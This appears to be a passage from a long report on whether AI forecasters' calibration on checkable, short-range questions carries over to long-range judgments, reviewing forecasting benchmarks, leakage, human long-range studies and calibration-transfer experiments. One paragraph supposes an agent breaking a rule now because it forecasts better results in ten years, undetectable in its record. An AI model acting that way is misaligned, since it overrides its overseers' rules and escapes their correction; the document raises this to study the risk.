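On questions answered within months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question that summer. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a lead at least that large about 94% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025,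 the professionals had led by 20 points.

The tie applies only to the best bots working as a team. Professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking, and a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points. The scores measure overall accuracy, so they don't directly show whether the bots are calibrated.

A second comparison had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, concludes that the best models have probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, which supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It says it hasn't found language models to be as good as superforecasters in its own work, though it admits that its sample is small. It also points out that Metaculus's questions are all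 short-term. That objection matters more here than who is ahead, because a good record over three months may be weak evidence of accuracy over 15 years.

### Training on events that have already happened

A developer can train a model to forecast without waiting for events to happen by hiding everything published after some past date, asking the model what came next, and scoring its answer immediately.

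In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B this way on 5,120 yes-or-no questions. They generated the questions from news articles published before a given date. The model read only those articles, reasoned, and gave a probability. A separate model with access to later news determined what had happened, and the forecast was scored against that outcome with the logarithmic rule. As in Hathidara's experiment, the training favoured the better of several attempts, here four forecasts for each event. All the events resolved after the model's original training data ended, so it could not remember the answers.

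| 293 Metaculus questions | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before this training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| The same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger model without this training | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after this training | 0.179 | 0.104 |

Before the training, the model's Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. After the training, its expected calibration error (ECE) had halved. Some of the remaining error is probably chance, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically show an ECE of around 0.05 on so few questions.

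Turtel and colleagues work for a company that offers a tool for generating such data, but another group has also improved calibration with this kind of training. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used 2,113 questions from the betting market Polymarket to train an agent that did its own web searches. The agent's ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Its Brier score on 265 new questions was 0.254, narrowly better than Claude Opus 4.5's but slightly worse than always answering 50%. Better forecasts were possible, since the market's own prices, which the agents could not see, scored 0.189. The agent had become better calibrated, but its forecasts were still not useful for telling which events would happen.

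### Biases of past events

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways information about the outcome can reach the model: feature leakage, in which the material given to the model contains later information, and parametric leakage, in which the model has already learned the outcome in training.

Search engines are a common source of feature leakage. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got prominent results about US politics, although the date became associated with US politics only in 2021. The search engine probably used later data to rank the older pages.

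A small amount of leakage can greatly improve a score. Suppose a model would honestly give 60% to an event that did happen, for a squared error of 0.16. If a faint memory of the outcome pulls the forecast halfway to certainty, the model says 80% and its squared error is 0.04. Half the leak has removed three-quarters of the error. In general, a pull of *w* toward the outcome multiplies the error by 1 − *w* and so removes a share of the squared error equal to

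1 − (1 − *w*)² = *w*(2 − *w*).

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives this formula and shows that the usual test for leakage doesn't work. The test looks for better scores on events from before the end of a model's training data than on later ones. But models know more about the period around that date, so their scores fall with distance from it even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on events that came after their training data ended, and four still showed the pattern that testers take for leakage. Using better methods, they examined five models that the usual test would have flagged and found no significant leakage at the dates they tested.

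The choice of questions can reveal the answers even if no later information leaks to the model. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, someone in 2025 tests a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of one published set of questions and 10% of another allowed this kind of deduction. The problem would be far worse for long-range questions. Among 25-year forecasts made ten years ago, those that already have answers are mostly about events that have happened.

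Questions written from later news have a similar bias, because newspapers seldom report that nothing happened. On one such set, simple classifiers could get more than 80% of the answers right by exploiting shortcuts in the questions. Turtel and colleagues reduced this problem by writing questions from earlier articles. However, they discarded questions whose outcomes the second model couldn't establish with confidence, and the discarded questions may more often have been about events that never happened.

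The most important limit for long-run judgments is the length of the forecasts, which ranged from days to several weeks in Turtel and colleagues' work and from 7 to 90 days in Afifi and colleagues'. A model can genuinely forecast past events only if they happened after its training data ended, so a model whose data ended a year ago can practise on forecasts of up to a year. Even that is difficult, because a model trained on spring's events has that information when it forecasts summer's. Training on events in date order stops later events from revealing earlier ones, but Paleka and colleagues point out that it teaches the model to predict only over shorter periods.

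A developer could give a model practice at ten-year forecasts by training it only on text from 2016 or earlier. Such a model would be badly out of date, and its forecasts would all concern the same decade. Thousands of questions about that decade would provide far fewer independent lessons, because the Covid-19 pandemic affected so many of the answers.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

The best evidence about long-range judgment comes from human forecasters. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secession and border changes. The researchers counted forecasters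 as specialists if the subject was a large part of their professional work.

| Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always stating the actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
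| Borders: always stating the actual frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Specialists were significantly better than generalists at forecasting nuclear proliferation, but they had no advantage on borders. Both groups usually beat a forecaster who always states the actual frequency, a demanding comparison because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

Accuracy also fell faster on borders, where expertise had given no early advantage. The Brier score rose by about 0.005 a year, compared with 0.002 for nuclear weapons. Some of this increase reflects greater difficulty rather than a loss of skill, because more had changed after 25 years than after five. The error of a constant forecast equal to the actual frequency rose by about 0.08 on both subjects. But the nuclear specialists' lead over that forecast grew from nothing to 0.05, while the lead on borders shrank from 0.03 to 0.02. The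 conclusion therefore holds after allowing for the difference in difficulty.

Tetlock and colleagues also scored calibration separately, and that part of the score was only 0.002 or 0.003 for every group. This corresponds to a typical gap of about five percentage points between the probabilities forecast and how often the changes happened. The nuclear specialists' advantage came mostly from discrimination. On average, they gave a 72% chance to changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists.

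These forecasters were well calibrated even though they had presumably never seen the results of their own 25-year forecasts. Good calibration was not very hard to achieve on nuclear weapons. Only 8% of the possible changes happened, averaged over the three periods, so someone who always said 0% would have had a calibration error of 0.006 (0.08²). The same strategy would have given 0.023 on borders, so the forecasters must have had a fair idea of how often borders change, which fits the earlier finding that people can learn such frequencies from sources other than their own forecasts. But these figures combine all three periods. At 25 years, the actual frequency of proliferation was 12%, and forecasts of it were on average 6 points too high.

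The forecasters also had to work out how risk accumulates over time. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. People whose five-year forecasts were 10% or more usually gave 25-year forecasts that were lower than this calculation implies. A model could do the arithmetic correctly, but the answer would still depend on the risk staying the same for 25 years.

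The study is small, and its nuclear result depends on just three changes, in India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Only four people in the 1988 group and 11 in the 1997 group were nuclear specialists. Forecasters had about a minute per country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. To give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects, on which 5% to 25% of cases would change over 25 years. The results therefore can't show how well people forecast consequences in general.

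### Why there are so few other records

Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy looked for a large record of successes and failures in long-range forecasting, which people have done for decades. He concluded that we can learn very little from past forecasts.

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to score. One 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. Researchers scoring a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be at least 14 years old in 2000 found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

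Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so even a complete list of their hits and misses would not show whether they were calibrated. It is hard to tell a skilled forecast from an easy one because there is usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with. The forecasters had little reason to try hard, since as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies ever checked the results. When one method seems to have worked better than another, the studies rarely show why. It is also unclear how much any of this applies to someone forecasting different things by different methods.

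A developer could avoid several of these problems with little effort. A language model can write thousands of precise forecasts with probabilities, and the developer can store them with simple forecasts for comparison and a plan for scoring them. In 2041, the scored forecasts would be a much better record than the one Muehlhauser found. But they would come from a 15-year-old model, and people couldn't use the results in decisions they make before then.

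### How far ahead anyone can see

Tetlock and colleagues describe two schools of thought about such evidence. Radical sceptics think long-range political forecasting is futile because tiny events that nobody can detect in time can change the course of history. They can dismiss the nuclear result as an isolated success on easy questions in a quiet period. On this view, a model that gives confident probabilities about the world in 25 years is overconfident on almost every interesting question.

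Moderates expect some subjects to be predictable and others not. For example, building a nuclear weapon takes time, and in 1997 specialists knew which countries had programmes, which felt threatened and which might yield to outside pressure. Moderates also argue that giving a good record no weight amounts to being certain that the past is no longer informative.

The moderate view seems better supported for slow-moving quantities, if only because the sceptics make such a strong claim that one clear exception counts against it. But three events in one period are weak evidence that the exception is real, and Tetlock and colleagues themselves warn against sweeping conclusions. Moderates would also have to say in advance which quantities are predictable. The specialists on borders presumably thought they knew their subject too, and a forecaster who relies on past rates of change will do badly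 if those rates change.

Forecasts of nuclear war show how much a forecaster's record can depend on luck. In 1997, specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and generalists at 13%. None were used, so the specialists scored better, but the generalists would have scored better if one had been used before 2007. As with epidemics, the years without nuclear use can't show who was closer to the truth. Even at a risk of 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war would have been 28% (0.95²⁵).

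### The alternative that nobody observes

Sceptics and moderates disagree about whether people can forecast what will happen. Choosing an action for its long-run effects also requires forecasting what would happen without that action.

Suppose the AI system in the first example gives the town centre a 70% chance of having at least 20,000 jobs in 2041 with the tram, and a 50% chance with the bypass. The council builds the tram, and in 2041 the centre has 21,000 jobs. The 70% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09, but the 50% forecast can't be scored because the bypass was never built. The advice was bad if the centre would have had 23,000 jobs with the bypass and good if it would have had 17,000, but the observed count is 21,000 either way.

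More towns would not help if they all followed the advice. Suppose 100 similar towns build trams and 70 of them reach their targets:

| | If the bypass would have worked in 50 towns | If the bypass would have worked in 90 towns |
|---|---|---|
| Towns that reach the target with the tram | 70 | 70 |
| Towns that would have reached it with the bypass | 50 | 90 |
| Result of the advice | 20 more successes | 20 fewer successes |

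Only the first row is ever visible, and it shows perfect calibration even if the system's advice has harmed 20 towns on balance. Training the system on this record would therefore not correct the advice. The refused requests discussed earlier also leave gaps in the record, but an investigator can still examine those requests, which is not possible with a bypass that nobody built.

Some towns will ignore the advice and build a bypass, and researchers could compare them with the others. But those towns may differ in other ways, such as having more through traffic. Random assignment would solve that problem, as with the server warnings. With 50 towns in each group, chance would typically shift the measured difference by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so the expected difference of 20 points would be just large enough to detect. If the tram raised the chance of success by only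 five points, the experiment would need about 700 towns in each group. Either way, the results would take 15 years.

For many of the most important choices, such an experiment is impossible. A government deciding whether to pass a law on AI, or a developer deciding whether to release a model, can observe the results of only one choice, and effects that spread across borders leave no unaffected group for comparison. Tetlock and colleagues call the feedback from "a single run of history" impoverished, and suggest that forecasters practise on simulations of complex systems such as battlefields or financial markets. A simulation can be run again with the other choice, which supplies the missing comparison. But a forecaster who learns from it becomes calibrated about the simulation, and nobody has scored the further forecast that real trams affect real towns in the same way.

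This matters most when a model would accept a definite loss now for a later benefit. Suppose an agent breaks a rule today because it estimates that this will lead to better results in ten years. People can see immediately that it broke the rule, but not whether the results are better. If the agent habitually overestimates how much good its preferred actions do, people may never find the error in its record, even if all its forecasts that can be scored are well calibrated.

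## Whether calibration learned on checkable questions carries over to others

A model's good record on forecasts that people can score would be more reassuring if its calibration carried over to other forecasts, which psychologists call transfer. If a model could learn calibration from mathematics problems and next month's news, where outcomes are easy to check, a developer might reasonably trust its probabilities about the effects of a release or the number of jobs in a town in 2041.

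The argument for expecting transfer has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Calibration is partly a general skill of reading one's own uncertainty.
2. Training on checkable questions teaches that skill.
3. Questions that nobody can check draw on the same signals of uncertainty.
4. A model trained on checkable questions will therefore be calibrated on the others too.

If calibration is only partly general, the rest has to be learned separately for each subject, which requires outcomes from that subject.

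### A sense of doubt and a number for it

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) describe giving a probability as a two-step process in which a person first senses how sure she is and then translates that feeling into a number. People are generally right more often when they give higher probabilities, so they seem to sense their uncertainty with some success. Koriat and colleagues suggest that poor calibration may come mainly from the translation, which training might correct.

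If they are right, transfer is plausible. Someone who learns that she is right only 75% of the time when she feels "95% sure" could apply that correction to other subjects, provided the same feeling goes with the same success rate there. But suppose that when she feels this sure, she is right 75% of the time about capital cities and 50% of the time about medicine. The correction she learned from cities will leave her 25 points overconfident about medicine, and she won't find out without seeing medical outcomes.

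The general skill may also consist of separate skills, since reducing overconfidence and improving discrimination took different kinds of training in Stone and Opel's art-history experiment.

### People trained on one subject and tested on another

Weather forecasters are very well calibrated about rain, but Gideon Keren found in 1985 that they were no better calibrated than students on general-knowledge questions. This suggests that their work had taught them how often weather forecasts are wrong, rather than how to judge their own uncertainty in general.

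Meteorologists get feedback on only one subject and have little reason to apply it elsewhere, so deliberate training might carry over better. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 training sessions and then tested them on other tasks that required probabilities. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. About a third of the participants had seemed to use probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before any training, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff could not explain this or the failures to generalise.

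Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, tested whether general calibration training would help people in their own profession. They asked 54 current and recent petroleum students questions such as how many countries the Nile crosses, and had them answer with ranges that had an 80% chance of containing the right answer. Some then received a document with evidence of their own overconfidence and advice to give wider ranges.

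The trained students' ranges contained the true answer 42% of the time before training and 59% afterwards, still far short of 80%. On petroleum engineering questions the figure was 50%, not statistically different from that of untrained students.

Babadimas and colleagues point out that 50% is significantly better than 42%, so some of the training may have carried over. The comparison with untrained students is more direct, but 72% of those students had previously taken a course that taught calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group, and this difference could have hidden some transfer. Any transfer was well short of complete.

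Their explanation is that students didn't recognise that a lesson about general knowledge also applied to engineering. A reminder might easily fix that. They also cite experiments by Adams and Adams in which people trained on several tasks improved somewhat on a new one, so varied practice may help people see what the tasks have in common.

### Models trained on mathematics and tested on facts

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to answer mathematics problems and state its confidence in each answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. They then tested the model on 100 very hard mathematics problems and, with no further training, on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions.

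They also tried taking confidence from a second network, the critic, which learns during training to predict the reward an answer will earn. Its prediction can serve as a probability that the answer is correct.

| | ECE, hard mathematics | ECE, facts | AUROC, facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Confidence the trained model states | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Critic's prediction | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

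The training reduced miscalibration on factual questions, and Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a learnable skill independent of factual knowledge. But the model answered only about 6% of these questions correctly, both before and after training. When a model is wrong about almost everything, anything that makes it less confident will improve its calibration. Its calibration error of 0.46 after training suggests that its average confidence was still around 50%. Always stating 0% confidence would have produced a better Brier score (0.06) than the trained model's 0.34.

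The rise in AUROC is better evidence of transfer, because lowering every probability equally would not have produced it. After training on mathematics alone, the model was better at telling its correct factual answers from its wrong ones.

The critic's results show that good calibration on the training subject may not carry over to other subjects. Its predictions had the smallest calibration error on mathematics but the larger error of the two methods on facts. It still ranked factual answers by how likely they were to be right slightly better than the model's stated confidence did. It seems to have learned in general which answers were more likely to be right, but to have learned from mathematics what probabilities to assign them.

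In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026), the calibration of a small separate network carried over from mathematics problems to factual questions. The network read the internal activity of a larger model, Qwen3-8B, as it answered mathematics problems during the model's own training, and learned to predict which answers were correct. Ni and colleagues then applied the network to five sets of factual questions and compared it with two methods that train the model to state its own confidence, one from *Beyond Binary Rewards* and one that Ma and colleagues developed.

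| ECE | Mathematics | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model's stated confidence | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| *Beyond Binary Rewards* method | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Ma and colleagues' method | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Separate network, trained only on the final model's answers | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Separate network, trained on answers from throughout training | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The result in the last row is the strongest evidence for transfer in these studies. The network had received no outcomes for factual questions, yet it lowered its confidence by roughly the right amount. On mathematics, its average confidence was 59%, and the model was right 64% of the time. On one set of factual questions the figures were 35% and 32%, and on another they were 33% and 34%.

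Errors on some sets were larger than the average suggests. The model did best on WebQuestions, where it was right 57% of the time and the network estimated 44%. The calibration error was about 0.03 or 0.04 on two sets and averaged about 0.15 on the other three. Discrimination also got worse. A version of the network that learned only whether each answer was right had an AUROC of 0.90 on mathematics and 0.73 on facts.

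Ni and colleagues think it helps that the network learns from many stages of the model's training, including early failures that later become rare. The comparison between the last two rows supports this, and so do Adams and Adams's results with varied tasks. However, the method requires access to the model's internal activity and doesn't improve the confidence that the model itself states.

### Why stated confidence transfers badly

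Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, used mathematics problems to train a model's stated confidence in five different ways, then tested each version on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions. The calibration error was 0.14 on mathematics and 0.31 on the other questions with the *Beyond Binary Rewards* method, and 0.12 and 0.32 with Ma and colleagues' method. The untrained model's error on the other questions was 0.47, so some of the improvement carried over, but with both methods the error was still more than twice as large outside mathematics.

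Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the model's habits before this training. The three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Training rewards only the numbers that a model actually tries, so it has few chances to reinforce a low one. If the model states confidence value *i* with probability π*ᵢ*, the strength of the push towards that value is

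π*ᵢ*(*uᵢ* − *J*),

where *uᵢ* is the expected reward for stating it and *J* is the model's average reward.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states "95%" in 99 responses out of 100 and "30%" in the other. Stating 30% earns 0.42 more on average, but the push towards it is only about 0.004. If the model stated each number half the time, the push would be about 25 times as strong.

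A model in this position can reduce its average error by slightly lowering its usual high confidence, without learning which answers deserve low confidence. This works only while the questions stay about as hard. When Wang and colleagues gave a trained model a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Calibration can therefore transfer poorly even within one subject. Ma and colleagues' method had an average calibration error of 0.12 across the mathematics sets but 0.29 on that harder set, nearly as large as the error outside mathematics. Some apparent failures to transfer between subjects may be failures to adjust to difficulty.

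To fix this, Wang and colleagues first had the model imitate examples with confidence values spread evenly across the scale. They then applied the *Beyond Binary Rewards* method, and the error fell to 0.09 on mathematics and 0.18 on other questions. The imitation stage alone raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.72 to 0.80 but lowered it on other questions from 0.66 to 0.61, so training can improve a model's discrimination in one subject and damage it in others.

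### From forecasts to exam questions

Training on forecasts might teach a general skill better, because the questions are varied and the model could have memorized few of the answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster8B on about 50,000 questions written from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. The model became better calibrated on news from later months. Its calibration also improved on SimpleQA and two sets of exam questions, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, none of which it had trained on.

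This is evidence for a general skill, but the transfer was from forecasting events that take months to settle to answering exam questions with fixed answers, where feedback is quicker. The hopeful argument depends on transfer to questions with slower feedback. Even within forecasting, training on open-ended questions alone did not improve the model's performance on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 yes-or-no questions to the training.

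In one test, they asked for probabilities of events up to 2028, whose outcomes nobody knew yet, and checked whether the answers contradicted each other. For example, an event can't be more likely to happen by 2027 than by 2028. Contradictions that would let a bettor make a guaranteed profit fell by 44%, and a second measure of inconsistency improved by 19%. But consistent probabilities can still be badly wrong. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance by 2027 and 2% by 2028, and another gives the same event 40% and 60%, both are consistent.

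These four studies measured calibration only on questions with an answer key, because calibration error cannot be computed without one. They therefore show transfer between kinds of checkable question, but do not directly test the premise that confidence on uncheckable questions depends on the same signals.

Checkable questions also differ from other questions in ways that could affect whether calibration carries over. Chandak and colleagues started with about 745,000 candidate questions and kept 7%. The most common problem was that the news article did not clearly settle the answer. A model trained on the questions they kept has learned from short, definite answers that a newspaper reported on time, while the answer to a question about the long-run effects of an AI release has none of these features.

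### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A forecasting tournament provides some evidence about how people's short-run accuracy relates to their beliefs about the distant future. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about risks to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, which the institute analysed in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

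Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Probability given to the actual outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
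| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had earned their title on other questions, mostly about world politics, so their calibration seems not to have carried over to these. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because all four outcomes had a common cause and may reflect little more than one mistake about the speed of AI progress. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But if a single surprise, such as faster progress in training methods, would produce all four together, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%.

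The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters and experts both expected green hydrogen to cost much less by 2024 than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The institute also compared each person's accuracy on the 38 questions with their beliefs about the risks humanity faces by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most and least accurate forecasters did not differ systematically in their views of the long-run risks. Parry and colleagues similarly found that the people who best predicted the laboratory trial still disagreed widely about the chance of an outbreak.

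Short-run skill may still help in judging long-run risk. Nobody knows yet whose long-run estimates are right, so the tournament can't show whether forecasters with accurate short-run predictions make better ones. It shows only that choosing the people with the best short-run scores would not have settled the disagreement. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to weight experts' long-run estimates by their answers to seed questions (questions with known answers).

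The missing correlation could also be due to noise. Some of the variation in people's scores comes from lasting skill and the rest from luck. If beliefs about risk are measured accurately, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the share due to skill. With a true correlation of 0.4 and a share of 10%, the observed correlation would be about 0.13. In a sample of 169 people, a correlation that small would fail to reach statistical significance more than half the time. The share is unknown but may well be low, since *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) argues from a mathematical model that even 100 questions are too few to reveal differences in long-run accuracy.

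A strong correlation would not have proved much either. Simply predicting that nothing would change did better than individual forecasters in this tournament, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. People who habitually expect little to change would tend to score well on such questions and also give low probabilities to catastrophe in 2100. The resulting correlation would look like evidence that accurate forecasters think the risk is low, even though the same habit would make them miss a catastrophe that was coming.

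The next group of questions will be answered in 2030, showing whether people who are accurate over three years are also accurate over eight. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can become calibrated on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) from direct experience. It also acknowledges that the problem of applying track records to long-range questions is still unsolved.

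### Two models with identical records

Checkable data alone, however much there is, can't show whether a model's calibration carries over to questions that can't be checked. Suppose models A and B have both answered 100,000 checkable questions and gave the same probability as each other on every one, so their calibration errors, AUROCs and Brier scores are identical. Suppose also that there are 100 questions about the effects of AI releases that nobody can ever check, and that the true answer to 30 of them is yes. Model A gives each a 5% chance, and model B gives each 55%.

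A and B are both wrong by 25 points, in opposite directions. A developer who cancels any release with more than a 20% chance of serious harm would proceed on A's advice and stop on B's, and would have no evidence about which to believe. Another 100,000 checkable questions wouldn't help if A and B agreed on those too. Training can't favour one over the other either, because both would earn the same reward on every checkable question.

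Such models needn't be trying to deceive anyone. Model A might have learned about AI releases mainly from companies' reassuring announcements, and model B mainly from warnings of disaster. Training on mathematics and sports results could make both well calibrated on those subjects without changing what either had learned about releases.

All 100 answers are also likely to share errors, since they depend on the same few assumptions about how quickly AI will improve and how people will use it. Kadane and Lichtenstein showed that a judge who doesn't learn the outcomes can expect to be calibrated only if the events seem independent, and concluded that training people to be calibrated may be misplaced. That is a fair warning about these 100 questions, but it seems too pessimistic about questions with known outcomes, where training clearly works.

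### What makes an extrapolation reasonable

The best reply is that scientists routinely extrapolate. One could invent two theories of astronomy that fit every eclipse so far but predict different dates for the next one, and nobody takes this as a reason to doubt the date astronomers give. If a prediction were worthless whenever a rival theory with the same track record contradicted it, nobody could predict anything.

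The reply is right that the possibility of model B is not by itself a reason to distrust model A. But astronomers have reasons beyond the record of past eclipses to prefer one theory over another, and a developer needs similar reasons to prefer one model over the other.

Radiocarbon dating is a useful comparison because its early users extrapolated far beyond what they could observe directly. Physicists measure the decay of carbon-14 over a few years, and archaeologists use the result to date wood that is thousands of years old. One reason to trust this extrapolation is that the same physical process governs decay in new and old wood. Another is that scientists checked radiocarbon dates against tree-ring counts for older and older wood.

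Those tests were necessary because, although the mechanism was right, early users had wrongly assumed that the air always contained the same proportion of carbon-14. Some dates were wrong by centuries. Scientists could use the tree rings to measure how the error changed with age and correct for it.

There is some evidence that calibration relies on the same mechanism in mathematics and factual questions. A model's internal activity contains information about whether its answer is correct, and Ni and colleagues' network could detect this information in both subjects. It's plausible that something similar happens whenever the model either knows an answer or is guessing.

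The mechanism is much less likely to extend to predictions about the effects of a release, where the model may have no answer to remember or work out and most of the uncertainty is about what other people will do. Nobody has shown that a model's internal activity differs between a 1-in-100 event and a 1-in-10,000 event when the model has never seen either happen. Predictions of a model's own conduct may need yet another source of information, which would fit the narrow gains Blandfort and Pawar got from training models on their own records.

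Developers can already test whether calibration carries over to questions increasingly unlike those used in training. A developer could train a model's calibration on mathematics alone and then test it, with no further training, on factual questions and on predictions about next week's news, next year's news and its own success at long tasks. The developer should decide in advance how to rank these tests by their distance from mathematics, so that it can't later describe whichever test went badly as the most distant.

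| Invented ECEs | Mathematics | Facts | News in a week | News in a year | Own long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Model D | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Model C gets worse gradually, so the developer could reasonably guess that one further step would raise the error to about 0.15, and allow for that. Model D looks better until the last test. A developer who stopped after the fourth test would have trusted it too much. Even with the last result, the developer has little basis for guessing the error on anything more distant.

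It is hard to decide what counts as distance. Wang and colleagues' models did badly on harder problems within mathematics, so a change in difficulty can matter as much as a change of subject. Distance in time, how rare the event is, and whether someone is trying to prevent the forecast from coming true could matter too. Tests that vary only the subject would miss these effects.

A developer worried about release judgments could therefore choose checkable questions that resemble them. To test whether a model is too reassuring about its own developer, the developer could ask it how likely the company's next product is to have a serious security flaw within three months, and ask the same about competitors' products. Model A might do badly on that test if its optimism came from company announcements, and its record would then no longer match Model B's. Many models that look equally well calibrated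 today would probably get different results on tests like this. The tests would still miss an error that affects only judgments about catastrophes.

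## What can stand in for missing outcomes

A developer who can't see how a model's judgments turn out can instead check whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, how it does on questions with known answers, whether it predicts early signs of a late outcome, or how closely it agrees with other judges. Sometimes the developer can also pay to find out the missing outcomes. All of these checks catch some bad judges, but a judge can pass any of them and still be badly wrong.

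### Answers that have to fit together

A coherence check asks a model related questions separately and tests whether the answers obey the laws of probability. For example, Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, independent from year to year, implies a 63.4% chance over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If a model treats the risk as constant and independent but answers "1%" for both the year and the century, at least one answer is wrong, and the developer can tell without waiting a century.

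Suppose the true risk is 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over a century. A model that answers 1% a year and 63.4% over a century passes the check, although both answers are far too high. If it answered 10% for the century instead, it would fail, even though that answer is nearly right. Raising the 10% to 63.4% would make its answers coherent but much less accurate.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models with ten such checks. They measured incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. If a model gives an event probability *p* and gives its opposite probability *q*, the profit is

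−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

This is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1, and about 0.01 when they are 50% and 60%. Paleka and colleagues counted 0.01 or more as a failure, and OpenAI's o1-mini failed on 58% of the pairs they wrote from questions on forecasting sites.

Coherence can indicate accuracy only if incoherent forecasters also tend to be inaccurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by comparing models' incoherence with their Brier scores on questions whose answers were known.

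| Correlation with the Brier score | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherence, all ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Incoherence, conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Incoherence, an event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Errors on a standard exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

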